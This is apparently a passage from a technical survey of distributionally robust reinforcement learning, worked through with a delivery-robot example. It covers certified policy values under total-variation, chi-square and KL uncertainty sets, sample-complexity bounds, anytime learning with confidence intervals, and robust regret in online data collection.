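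### When to keep the old policy

The analyst can use any of these methods, with any threshold, to propose a policy from one part of the log, and then certify the improvement on the rest. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) takes this approach for a choice between two actions. The learner may abstain on some cases, which the old policy then decides. Held-out data provide a lower bound on the improvement. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the error rate stayed at or below 5%. For longer runs, a proposal that changes only a few decisions also keeps the importance weights small.

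If no candidate has a lower bound on its improvement above zero, the method should keep the old policy. A guarantee that the new policy is at most 8 worse is not a reason to switch, unless the new policy has some other advantage, such as a lower cost. The method will also often keep the old policy if that policy always takes the same action in a given state, because the log then contains no data on the other actions.

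Keeping the old policy means only that the data do not support replacing it. Another policy may still be better, and the old one may not be good enough. If the task requires an absolute certificate and neither policy has one, the analyst should run neither.

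## Allowing for conditions that differ from the data

The certificates so far hold only if the robot works in the conditions that produced its log. To allow for changes such as the wet floor in the first section, distributionally robust offline learning evaluates a policy by its lowest value over all models within the deployment radius $\rho$ of the true model $P^*$. Papers in this field call the model at the centre of the set the nominal model. A common choice of distance is total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which is half their L1 distance. With a TV radius of 0.05 per step, the wet floor is the robot's worst model, and the robust value is 0.85² = 0.7225 instead of 0.81. An analyst who knew the true model exactly could not guarantee more over this set.

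### Two kinds of caution

The analyst knows only the estimated model. If she subtracts the deployment radius from each of its frequencies, she gets (0.91 − 0.05) × (0.901 − 0.05), or about 0.732. This is above 0.7225, so it isn't a valid bound. Both frequencies in her log happened to be higher than the true probabilities, and the deployment radius doesn't account for that.

She needs a statistical set $\mathcal{P}(D)$ as well, and takes two minima:

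$$c(D) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(D)} \;\; \min_{Q \text{ within } \rho \text{ of } P} V^\pi_Q .$$

The containment argument shows that this certificate holds for every model within $\rho$ of $P^*$, with the same confidence as before. The Clopper–Pearson lower bounds give a certificate of (0.854 − 0.05) × (0.840 − 0.05), or about 0.635.

More data removes only the statistical part of the loss. The table uses Hoeffding intervals and assumes that the frequencies equal the true probabilities.

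| Runs in the log | Certified value, same conditions | Certified value, TV radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.628 | 0.551 |
| 20,000 | 0.791 | 0.704 |
| Unlimited | 0.81 | 0.7225 |

For TV, she can add the two radii, because TV satisfies the triangle inequality. At the junction with three successors, Weissman's ball had a TV radius of 0.155 and gave a worst-case value of 0.46. Adding a deployment radius of 0.05 lowers this to about 0.415.

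### Total variation, chi-square and KL

Two other distances are common in this work. For a changed distribution $q$ and an original distribution $p$, they are

$$\chi^2(q\|p) = \sum_{s'} \frac{(q(s')-p(s'))^2}{p(s')}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_{s'} q(s')\ln\frac{q(s')}{p(s')} .$$

A chi-square radius of 0.0278 and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) radius of 0.0122 both allow the robot's 0.90 to fall to 0.85, just as a TV radius of 0.05 does. But the three sets place different limits on other probabilities, and the table shows how far each lets the probability of a failure rise.

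| Original failure probability | TV, 0.05 | Chi-square, 0.0278 | KL, 0.0122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.583 | 0.578 |
| 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters most in practice because chi-square and KL sets never allow an outcome that was impossible under the original conditions. If someone might install a new door across the corridor, only the total variation (TV) set covers that change.

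The robust Bellman recursion needs the worst expected value of the next state, which is a minimum over whole distributions. Each of these sets has a dual form that replaces the minimum with a search over a single number. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, give the form for TV:

$$\min_{\mathrm{TV}(q,p)\le\rho} \sum_{s'} q(s')v(s') = \max_{\alpha}\left\{ \sum_{s'} p(s')\min(v(s'),\alpha) - \rho\left(\alpha - \min_{s'} v(s')\right)\right\},$$

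where $\alpha$ ranges from the lowest to the highest value of $v$. The adversary moves probability as it did for the L1 ball, and the best $\alpha$ is the value of the last successor from which it takes any. At the junction, a radius of 0.155 takes probability only from the corridor, so $\alpha = 0.9$ and the result is 0.60 − 0.155 × 0.9, again about 0.46.

For KL the dual form is

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\left\{ -\lambda \ln \sum_{s'} p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda} - \lambda\rho \right\}.$$

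Here the adversary multiplies each successor's probability by $e^{-v(s')/\lambda}$ and rescales, which smoothly shifts probability towards bad outcomes. For one robot step with radius 0.0122, the best $\lambda$ is about 2.16 and the worst-case expected value is 0.85. As the radius grows, $\lambda$ shrinks. Once the radius reaches $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the worst successor, the adversary can make that successor certain. The robot's crash has probability 0.1, so this happens at a radius of $\ln 10$, about 2.3, and the certificate is then 0.

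### A pessimistic algorithm step by step

Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, combine a KL deployment radius with a penalty for scarce data. For runs of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the runs into two halves. Use the visit counts in one half to decide how many transitions to keep from the other, so that the number kept doesn't depend on the outcomes.
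2. Estimate the transition probabilities from the transitions kept.
3. Starting from the last step and working backwards, compute the worst-case value of each action from the KL dual form, using the estimated probabilities.
4. Subtract a penalty $b$ from each result, and replace anything negative with 0.
5. In each state, select the action with the highest remaining value.

With $K$ runs, $S$ states and $N$ visits to a state and action at a given step, the penalty is

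$$b = \min\left\{ c_b\,\frac{H}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(KHS/\delta)}{\hat p_{\min} N}},\; H \right\},$$

where $\hat p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive frequency among the successors and $c_b$ is a constant. An action with no data gets the full penalty $H$, so the policy avoids it if anything better is available.

Shi and Chi tested this on a gambling problem in which a player bets on coin flips and wins by reaching a balance of 50. The coin landed heads with probability 0.6 in the data. With 100 samples for each state, action and time step, the policy learned with the penalty had better worst-case performance than the one learned without it from every starting balance, though the advantage shrank as the amount of data grew.

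The formulas in the proof are far too conservative for a log like the robot's. At $\delta = 0.05$, the splitting step keeps no data from a state with fewer than 508 visits in the counting half, and the robot's log has only 100 runs in each half. Even without splitting, and with $c_b$ set to 1, the penalty exceeds the robot's largest possible return until the log has about 5.5 million runs. Much of this excess comes from the factor $1/\rho$, which makes the penalty grow as the deployment radius shrinks, even though the problem then approaches ordinary offline learning.

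### Data for states that only changed conditions reach

Suppose a ditch runs beside the corridor, and under the log's conditions the robot slides into it once in 1,000 runs. About 82% of logs with 200 runs contain no visit to the ditch. The missing visits hardly matter if conditions stay the same. But under the KL radius of 0.0122 the robot may slide in nine times as often, and under the TV radius 51 times as often. How well the policy gets out of the ditch then affects the robust value, and the log contains almost no data on that.

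Shi and Chi measure this problem with the robust single-policy clipped concentrability coefficient,

$$C_{\mathrm{rob}} = \max_{s,\,a,\,h,\;Q \text{ within } \rho \text{ of } P^*} \frac{\min\{d^Q_h(s,a),\, 1/S\}}{d^{\,b}_h(s,a)} .$$

The numerator contains the probability that the best robust policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ if the environment follows $Q$. The denominator is the probability that the behaviour policy did so in the recorded conditions. "Single-policy" means that the data need to cover only one policy's states and actions. "Clipped" means that the numerator is capped at $1/S$, so that frequently visited states don't inflate the coefficient. With $\rho = 0$, the coefficient is the usual measure of coverage in offline learning.

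If the behaviour policy always acts like the best robust policy, the ordinary unclipped ratio is 1 everywhere. But the ditch raises the robust coefficient to about 9 under the KL radius, and the data requirement is proportional to this coefficient. If the robot never slid into the ditch in the old conditions, an environment in the TV set could still send it there. The coefficient is then infinite, and no amount of the same data would meet the requirement. *ORVIT* (2025) objects to an assumption similar to that of a finite coefficient in work on learning by interaction, because the learner cannot know beforehand whether it holds.

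Poor coverage can make a certificate from the two minima too low to be useful, but not invalid.

### Double pessimism and larger models

Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn this combination into a general principle of being pessimistic about both the estimated model and changes to the environment. Shi and Chi's penalty was designed for tables of states with KL sets. Double pessimism doesn't require a particular estimation method, so it extends to factored models and to models that use kernels or neural networks to represent many states.

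The method needs data that cover the best robust policy in the perturbed models. The bound on its shortfall from that policy shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ trajectories, so four times as many trajectories halve the bound. Collecting more trajectories does not remove the deployment loss.

Blanchet and colleagues cite 2022 work on linear models by Ma and colleagues, in which the transition probabilities for each state and action are a known mixture of $d$ unknown distributions. The adversary changes those $d$ distributions instead of changing every state and action separately. A pessimistic algorithm again finds a nearly optimal robust policy from partial coverage. Restricting the adversary this way makes large problems manageable, but the certificate covers only changes that act through the shared distributions, so it may not cover a puddle in one doorway.

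### How much data each kind of set needs

A larger deployment radius can make learning easier. Shi and colleagues studied how many simulator samples an algorithm needs to find a policy whose robust value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and discount factor $\gamma$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers are:

| Problem | Samples needed |
|---|---|
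| No deployment radius | $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ |
| TV radius $\rho$ | $SA/((1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}\,\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Chi-square radius near 1 | $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ |

At a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, a TV radius of $\rho = 0.05$ reduces the requirement by a factor of 5. This is because the adversary can send the policy to the worst state with probability $\rho$ at every step, so a good starting state loses its advantage quickly. Let $R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest robust values. The reward for one step is at most 1, and only a fraction $1-\rho$ of the advantage remains after it, so $R \le 1 + \gamma(1-\rho)R$. At these settings $R$ is at most 16.8, while without the adversary it could be 100. The smaller range reduces the effect of estimation errors, but the guaranteed return is also lower.

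Chi-square sets can have the opposite effect. Their dual form is

$$\max_{\alpha}\left\{ \mathbb{E}_p[\min(v,\alpha)] - \sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\min(v,\alpha))}\right\},$$

and the square root magnifies small errors in rare probabilities. With a radius of 1, a crash probability of 0.0001 can rise to 0.0101, and one of 0.0004 to 0.0204. To know the worst case to within 0.01, the analyst has to distinguish two probabilities that differ by 0.0003. At a discount of 0.99 the requirement is about 100 times that of ordinary learning. Shi and colleagues extend both results to recorded data that cover every state and action, replacing $SA$ with one over the smallest share of the data that any pair has.

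*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest bounds so far for KL sets, also assuming a simulator. Robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning when the radius is below about the smaller of $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_{\min}$, the smallest positive transition probability. The new bounds therefore avoid the spurious growth of Shi and Chi's bound as the radius shrinks. But at a discount of 0.99 this limit is at most about 0.0001, and a radius of that size lowers the robot's 0.90 only to about 0.896. For radii around 1, robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning by a factor of at least order $1/(1-\gamma)$.

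At a radius of $\ln(1/p_{\min})$ or more, the adversary can always force the worst possible successor state. The learner then needs about $SA/p_{\min}$ samples, regardless of the desired accuracy, because it only has to observe which successor states are possible.

### Average reward and risk

Some systems run indefinitely, and their owners care about the long-run reward per step. In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) determine, up to logarithmic factors, how many samples this problem needs with total-variation uncertainty sets. That number depends on the bias span $H_0$, the largest difference that the starting state makes to total reward under the optimal policy.

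Changing the next-state distribution by $\rho$ changes the expected future advantage by at most $\rho H_0$ per step, so the average reward of the ordinary optimal policy falls by at most $\rho H_0$. If that policy earns 0.80 per step before the change, with a span $H_0$ of 4 and a radius $\rho$ of 0.01, it earns at least 0.76 in the worst case. No policy can have a robust value above 0.80, so an analyst who would accept a shortfall of 0.05 can ignore robustness when choosing the policy.

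When she needs more accuracy than that, the number of samples is of order

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\min\{H_0,H_\rho\} + \rho H_\rho^2\right),$$

where $H_\rho$ is the span of the robust problem. Bounds from 2025 and early 2026 grew with the square of a robust span. With $H_0 = 4$, $H_\rho = 100$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the bracket is 104, while the square of $H_\rho$ is 10,000. The procedure also works when the analyst knows neither span. Like the other simulator results, it assumes equal numbers of independent samples for every state and action, which a log rarely provides.

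The KL adversary is also related to risk aversion. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, replace the expected value at each step with $-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta v}]$, where a larger positive $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. This is the first term of the KL dual form with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. It corresponds to an adversary who is penalized for each unit of KL distance but has no fixed limit on that distance. Bahrami and colleagues prove that, for recorded data with partial coverage, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows exponentially in $|\beta|/(1-\gamma)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a discount of 0.99, the exponential factor is about 22,000.

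### Robust methods for ordinary offline learning

With a deployment radius of zero, the method reduces to the robust recursion over a statistical set from the earlier sections. This recursion is an alternative to the penalties common in offline learning, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains as a way to stop an algorithm from confidently choosing actions that the data barely cover. The recursion has a similar effect because its minimum equals the estimated expectation minus an amount that acts as the penalty. At the junction, the penalty was 0.155 × 0.9, or 0.14. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) uses a worst-case formulation in this way to make a learner avoid actions whose long-term results are sensitive to model errors.

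Wang and Zou (2023), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this approach can be as efficient as any other. With TV sets large enough to contain the true model, it needs on the order of $S^2C/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ recorded transitions, where $C$ is the ordinary clipped coefficient. Smaller chi-square sets, with a radius proportional to $1/N$, reduce this to $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$, which matches the theoretical minimum once the data set is large enough. The penalty implied by these smaller sets is proportional to the standard deviation of the next state's value divided by $\sqrt{N}$, so it is small where that value hardly varies.

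### From a rate to a certificate

Wang and Zou get their better rate by no longer requiring the set to contain the true model. They note that the resulting robust value may not be a lower bound on the true value, so it does not certify the policy's performance. Suppose a log records 200 attempts at a step, all successful. A chi-square or KL set of any radius around these frequencies contains only the distribution in which the robot never crashes, so the robust value of the step is 1. If the true crash probability is 0.01, 13% of logs with 200 attempts will show no crashes.

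The total variation (TV) set can include outcomes that don't appear in the data, but the radius printed in the paper is slightly too small when there are few successor states, so Weissman's inequality is the safer choice. For example, with two states, one action, success probabilities of one half and a permitted error probability of 5%, a normal approximation gives an actual error probability of about 11%.

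Rates also leave out constants that can be enormous. For 400 state-action pairs, a discount of 0.99, a TV radius of 0.05 and a target accuracy of 0.04, Shi and colleagues' formula gives 50 billion samples before constants. Their lower bound, with its constants included, proves only that about 530,000 are necessary. Their upper bound multiplies the 50 billion by a logarithm and an unspecified "large enough" constant. The bounds match as rates, but an analyst can't determine from them whether a million samples would be enough.

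These theorems limit how far the chosen policy falls short of the best robust policy. Because the best robust policy's value is unknown, they would not guarantee a minimum performance for the chosen policy even if every constant were known. The bounds also often depend on unknown quantities, such as $C_{\mathrm{rob}}$ and the smallest transition probability.

The analyst can still use any of these algorithms to propose a policy. To certify it, she builds a statistical set with explicit constants, enlarges it by the deployment radius and solves the recursion for that policy. The resulting guarantee contains no unknown constants. KL and chi-square radii don't add up as TV radii do, so with those divergences she should apply the deployment radius to every model in the statistical set. For the robot, the lowest probabilities in that set are the Clopper–Pearson lower bounds, 0.854 and 0.840. The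 KL radius of 0.0122 lowers them to 0.796 and 0.780, which certifies 0.62.

A convergence theorem with an explicit bound can also give concrete numbers. Ramani uses such a theorem to derive a sample size and a set radius that achieve a given accuracy at a given confidence level. For a fixed sample size, a smaller radius gives a tighter error bound but less confidence in it.

### Choosing the deployment radius

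An analyst cannot tell from a log of one set of conditions how much conditions will change. Shi and Chi take the radius as given and leave open how to tune it. In practice, the analyst has to get the radius from engineering tests, logs of earlier seasons or people who know the site.

An engineer may find a KL radius easier to judge when it is expressed as the change in probability it allows. In the gambler's problem, a radius of 0.01 allows the probability of heads to fall from 0.6 to about 0.53, and a radius of 0.2 allows it to fall to about 0.29.

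The number of steps also matters because the adversary uses its full radius at each one. On the earlier 20-step route, a TV radius of 0.05 lowers the completion rate from 82% to 29%. A radius that seems modest for one step may be implausibly pessimistic for the whole route.

If the radius is too small, the certificate does not cover the conditions the robot meets. If it is too large, the certificate may be useless, and a policy chosen for its robust value may perform worse than necessary. Suppose the robot can hand its parcel to a porter in the corridor, who always delivers it late, which earns a reward of 0.86. Driving is worth 0.90 in the recorded conditions but only 0.85 in the worst case under the KL radius of 0.0122, so the robust policy uses the porter. If the floor stays dry, this choice loses 0.04 on every parcel that reaches the corridor. Under the TV radius of 0.05, the porter can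 fail too, which lowers the worst-case value of using the porter to 0.86 × 0.95, about 0.82, so the robust policy drives.

Shi and Chi found the same trade-off when they tested policies learned with radii of 0.01 and 0.2 on coins with heads probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75. The ordinary optimal policy won most often when the probability was close to the original 0.6, but did much worse than the robust policies when the probability was below about 0.5.

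The analyst can compute the certified value for a range of radii and find the largest one at which the policy still meets its requirement. This needs no further correction, because the two minima give bounds that all hold at once, at every radius, whenever the statistical set contains the true model. If the robot must succeed in 60% of its runs, the Clopper–Pearson bounds allow a TV radius of up to 0.072 per step. People who know the building can then judge whether a wet floor might lower the robot's chance of clearing a step by more than 7 percentage points.

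## Collecting more trajectories without losing the guarantee

When a certificate is too low, the analyst can sometimes run the robot again to fill gaps that no analysis of the old log can fill. For example, creeping through the corridor succeeded in 19 of 20 recorded attempts, but its lower bound stays below that of driving until someone tries it about 70 more times. But the choice of new runs depends on the results of the old ones, and the analyst decides when to stop. Either can invalidate an interval that assumes a fixed number of visits.

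### The anytime-learning loop

In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen and colleagues alternate between computing a certificate and collecting data. The learner knows which transitions are possible and starts with an interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999 for each uncertain one. It then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the policy with the best robust value on the current interval MDP. If that value meets the requirement, stop.
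2. Compute the policy with the best value on the most favourable model in the set, and collect runs with it.
3. Update the intervals as soon as some visit count has doubled, and return to step 1.

The learner explores with an optimistic policy but still chooses the policy it would deploy pessimistically. In the robot's corridor, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 0.945 for driving and 0.999 for creeping, so the optimistic policy creeps. If creeping turns out to be worse, its upper bound falls and the learner goes back to driving. The learner restarts a run once it reaches a state where success is certain or impossible.

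The method is called "anytime" because the user can stop the loop after any round and have a policy and its robust value. If the goal is to maximise performance rather than meet a threshold, the user has to decide when to stop, because the learner cannot detect whether it has reached the maximum.

### Which intervals carry a guarantee

Suilen and colleagues compare three kinds of interval. The first is Hoeffding's. The second comes from UCRL2, an older algorithm for learning by interaction, and has half-width

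$$\sqrt{\frac{14\,|S|\,\ln(2|A|t/\gamma)}{N}},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps taken so far and $N$ the number of visits to the state-action pair. The third kind, linearly updating intervals, comes from Bayesian statistics. After $k$ successes in $N$ attempts, an interval from $\ell$ to $u$ becomes

$$\left[\,\frac{n\ell + k}{n+N},\;\; \frac{nu+k}{n+N}\,\right].$$

The strength $n$ is the number of imaginary attempts that the old interval represents. It starts at 10, or at 5 for a bound that the new data contradict, and grows by $N$ with each update. If the initial interval is nearly 0 to 1, the lower bound is the success rate after adding ten imaginary failures, and the upper bound is the rate after adding ten imaginary successes.

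For the robot's first step, with the error settings used earlier, the three methods give:

| Interval | 182 successes in 200 | 18,000 successes in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.805 to 1 | 0.8895 to 0.9105 |
| UCRL2 | 0 to 1 | 0.70 to 1 |
| Linearly updating | 0.867 to 0.914 | 0.89955 to 0.90005 |

Hoeffding's interval has its stated error probability when the number of visits is fixed in advance. The UCRL2 interval is valid at every count, because the term $\ln t$ lowers the permitted error probability as data arrive. It is also so wide that the robot would need about 88,000 visits to a state to reach a half-width of 0.1.

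Linearly updating intervals have no such guarantee. Their width shrinks as $1/N$, but the random error in a frequency shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the intervals eventually become narrower than the error they should cover. If the true probability is 0.9 and the data arrive in one batch, the lower bound exceeds the true value in about 2% of logs with 200 visits and about 42% of logs with 20,000. With 20,000 visits the excess is only a few thousandths, but the bound no longer has a useful confidence level.

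The experiments also weaken the Hoeffding guarantee. They centre the Hoeffding and UCRL2 intervals on an estimate that adds nine imaginary visits to each successor, but Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency. Suppose an action has five possible successors, one of which has probability 0.99, and the permitted error is 0.0001. After 45 visits, the estimate for that successor is at most 54/90, or 0.60, and the upper bound is at most 0.93, so the interval misses the true value in every possible log. If the likely successor is a crash, the certificate can be far too high. Centring the Hoeffding interval on the observed frequency fixes this. The UCRL2 intervals are wide enough to compensate for the imaginary visits.

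### What the experiments found

Suilen and colleagues ran each method 100 times on six problems, with up to a million trajectories per run. The problems were a chain of 30 states, an aircraft avoiding a collision, a slippery grid with traps, a choice among 99 slot-machine arms, and two versions of a betting game, one with good odds and one with bad. They tracked the current robust policy's true performance and how far its robust value was from it.

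Linearly updating intervals led to an optimal policy first on every problem, although Hoeffding intervals did about as well on the chain and the grid. UCRL2 was the slowest. On the chain, all three methods switched to a worse policy, probably because of unlucky estimates for late transitions. UCRL2 needed more than 100,000 trajectories to recover, while the other two recovered within about 100.

The gap between robust value and true performance also closed fastest with linearly updating intervals, as expected from their narrow widths. All three methods usually gave values below true performance, while plain point estimates often gave values above it. Because these curves are averages over repetitions, the bound may have been too high in individual runs even where the average is below the true value. The curves therefore show that linearly updating intervals find policies quickly, but they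 do not establish a confidence level.

### When the environment changes midway

In another experiment, the chain's transition probabilities swapped after 100 to 100,000 trajectories, so the best action became the worst. The paper limits the strength of linearly updating intervals, for example to between 20 and 30 imaginary attempts, so that old data lose influence. Only this method found the optimal policy both before and after the change, and it adapted faster with a lower limit. The paper left Hoeffding intervals out of this test because their guarantee is meaningless when the probabilities change.

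Suppose the robot attempted a step 20,000 times on a dry floor, with a success rate of 0.90. It then made 200 attempts on a wet floor, where the true rate is 0.70, and 140 succeeded. Pooling all the attempts gives a Hoeffding lower bound of 0.888, which is above the true wet-floor rate. A linearly updating interval with strength 20 moves to (20 × 0.90 + 140)/220, or about 0.718. This is much closer, but both ends of the interval are now near that value, so it also excludes the true rate.

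If the analyst knows from another source when the floor got wet, she can discard the earlier data. The 200 later attempts give a Hoeffding lower bound of 0.595, which is valid for the wet floor.

### Stopping at the first good value

Step 1 of the loop stops as soon as the robust value meets the requirement. Even if every interval has the correct error probability at each check, this rule raises the overall error probability, because each check gives the learner another chance of a lucky result.

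Suppose an analyst tests one policy directly and computes a 95% lower bound on its success rate after every batch of 1,000 runs. The true rate lies just below what the manager requires. The analyst stops and deploys the policy the first time the bound exceeds the requirement, so any early stop is a mistake. A normal approximation gives these error probabilities:

| Checks | Probability of a false certificate |
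|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 17% |

With unlimited checks, she is certain to stop eventually if the true rate is close enough to the requirement. False stops are rarer if the true rate is far below the requirement.

This problem is hard to notice when the intervals are loose. For a step with success probability 0.9, the Hoeffding margin used for the robot is 4.9 standard deviations, so thousands of checks would hardly ever produce a wrong bound. Clopper–Pearson intervals are tighter, so repeated checks would produce wrong bounds more often.

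If the analyst plans ten checks, she can allot a tenth of the allowed error probability to each. For 164 successes in 200 runs, this lowers the certified value from 0.769 to 0.740. The betting construction gives a lower value, 0.717, but it is valid after any number of runs, so she can check as often as she likes.

In the full loop, dividing the permitted error probability by the number of checks is not enough, because the visit counts at each check also depend on earlier outcomes. One remedy is to update each state-action pair's interval only when its visits reach 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, using exactly that many visits. There are 20 such counts up to a million visits. Dividing a permitted error probability of 0.0001 among them makes a Hoeffding interval 14% wider at the same count, and up to half the visits go unused until the next update. Another remedy is a time-uniform interval, which can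 use every visit immediately. Both remedies keep the guarantee for every policy at every check, so the learner can explore in any way.

### Learning to be robust without seeing the changed conditions

A learner can also collect runs under present conditions while searching for a policy that will perform well after conditions change. Let $V^{\pi,\rho}$ be a policy's worst performance within a deployment radius $\rho$ of the true model, and $V^{*,\rho}$ the best that any policy can achieve. If the learner uses policy $\pi_k$ in run $k$, its robust regret after $K$ runs is

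$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left( V^{*,\rho} - V^{\pi_k,\rho} \right).$$

A regret of 500 after 10,000 runs means the policies fell short of the best robust policy by 0.05 on average. Researchers look for algorithms whose regret over $K$ runs grows like $\sqrt{K}$, because a hundred times as many runs then cuts the average shortfall to a tenth. The learner never observes this shortfall, since all its runs take place under the present conditions.

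In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove that no algorithm can always achieve this with total variation (TV) sets. Their example has a good state, which earns 1 per step, and a bad state, which earns nothing. Every run starts in the good state and, under present conditions, stays there. In the bad state, one of two actions returns to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with a smaller probability $q$, but the learner does not know which action has the higher probability.

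A TV adversary of radius $\rho$ can move the agent to the bad state with probability $\rho$. Over three steps, the wrong action then lowers the robust value by $\rho(p-q)$, which is 0.04 per run when $\rho = 0.05$, $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$. The learner never sees the bad state, so it can only guess which action is right, and for at least one of the two possible models it loses 0.02 per run on average. The regret for that model is 200 after 10,000 runs and grows linearly with the number of runs. For longer runs, the lower bound on regret is of order $\rho HK$, where $H$ is the number of steps per run and $K$ is the number of runs.

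Lu and colleagues use the term "support shift" for the problem that arises when a policy can reach states in the changed environment that it cannot reach in the present one. No strategy for exploring the present environment will find those states. A simulator that can start in any state avoids this problem, as does a log that already covers the missing states.

Learning becomes possible if some state has a best robust value of zero, such as a crash that ends the robot's run with no reward. The TV adversary does the most damage by sending the agent to that state, where the choice of action doesn't matter because no policy can earn anything. Under this condition, Lu and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of $\min\{H, 1/\rho\}\,H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ samples to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust value, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions.

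### The visitation ratio and ORBIT

A state doesn't have to be unreachable to cause trouble. Like the ditch beside the corridor, it may be rare in training and still decide the worst case. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, measure this with the supremal visitation ratio

$$C = \sup_{\pi,\,h,\,s} \frac{q^\pi_h(s)}{d^\pi_h(s)},$$

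where $d^\pi_h(s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ under present conditions, and $q^\pi_h(s)$ is the same probability under the worst transitions for that policy. Under the earlier Kullback–Leibler (KL) radius, the ditch has a ratio of about 9. Without a deployment radius, $C$ is 1. The offline coverage coefficient compares visits with those of the behaviour policy, but here the same policy appears in both parts of the ratio.

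Their algorithm, Online Robust Bellman Iteration (ORBIT), works as follows in each run:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from all earlier runs.
2. Working backwards from the last step, compute the worst-case value of each action on the estimated model.
3. Add a bonus that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so that rarely tried actions look attractive.
4. Run the policy that selects the best-looking action in each state, and record the results.

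For TV sets, with high probability and leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

$$C S^2 A H^2 + \sqrt{C S^3 A H^4 K}.$$

With 25 states, five actions, 20 steps and $C = 10$, the paper's corresponding formula gives 125 billion runs for an average shortfall of 1, when returns can be as high as 20. The delivery robot's bonus is also large. With 10,000 planned runs and 95% confidence, it is still 1.17 at the start state after all 10,000 visits, which is more than the robot's maximum return of 1.

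He and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{CK}$ on the regret of any algorithm, with TV, chi-square or KL sets, so the dependence on $C$ is unavoidable. In their hardest examples $C = 2^{2A}$, about a million for ten actions, and the regret is at least of order $2^A\sqrt{K}$. These examples contain one critical state that is reached exponentially rarely in training but with constant probability in the worst case.

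An earlier paper by Dong et al. stated a regret bound of order $\sqrt{K}$ for TV sets, assuming that every transition is possible in training. Lu et al. and He et al. each report essential errors in its proofs and consider the result invalid. The assumption would not remove the difficulty, because a possible transition can still be too rare to learn about.

He and colleagues tested ORBIT on three small problems. In the first, they varied $C$ directly. With a fixed number of runs, the learned policy fell further below the best one as $C$ grew. In the second, with five states and five actions, an ordinary learner's performance dropped sharply as they perturbed the environment, and every robust policy did better once the perturbation exceeded 0.6. On Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice between holes, the robust policies did better in most cases.

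### Can a different uncertainty set avoid the ratio?

Ghosh, Atia and Wang dropped the visitation ratio. *ORVIT* reports regret of order $\sqrt{H^4(1+\sigma)SAK}$ for chi-square sets of radius $\sigma$, without assuming coverage. An earlier version, *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (2025), explains the choice of chi-square and KL sets by saying that rarely visited states do not affect these sets.

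This conflicts with He and colleagues' lower bound, and an example shows that the chi-square result cannot hold as stated. Suppose a robot faces a series of 60 forks. At each one, a gate sends it left or right with equal probability, whatever the robot does. Going left leads to a safe exit. Going right all 60 times leads to a room with two doors, one of which earns 1 and the other 0, and the robot can find out which is which only by trying them. The safe exit earns more than either door.

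A chi-square radius of 1 allows the adversary to turn a probability of one half into certainty. In the worst case, then, every run reaches the room, so the robust value depends only on the choice of door. But in training the robot reaches the room only about once in $10^{18}$ runs. Until then it has to guess, and for at least one arrangement of the doors its average shortfall is 0.5 or more. The formula in *ORVIT*, without constants and logarithms, gives a shortfall of 0.25 after about 60 billion runs. Logarithms cannot account for this difference, because each extra fork doubles the number of runs the robot needs, while the number given by the formula grows only as a power of the number of forks.

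This objection doesn't apply to the paper's KL bound, because the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. The corresponding number of samples includes $e^{2H^2}$, which is about $5\times10^{21}$ for five steps. The bound also requires all positive transition probabilities to exceed some minimum, as does He and colleagues' KL result. The algorithm doesn't need this minimum as an input, because its bonus uses the smallest positive frequency in the data.

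The algorithm may still work well where the critical states are easy to reach. *ORVIT* reports tests on a gambling problem and Frozen Lake, with horizons of 40 and 80 steps and 2,000 runs. Its algorithm had lower regret than both ORBIT and an ordinary learner, and needed fewer runs to reach the same accuracy.

### Large state spaces and several agents

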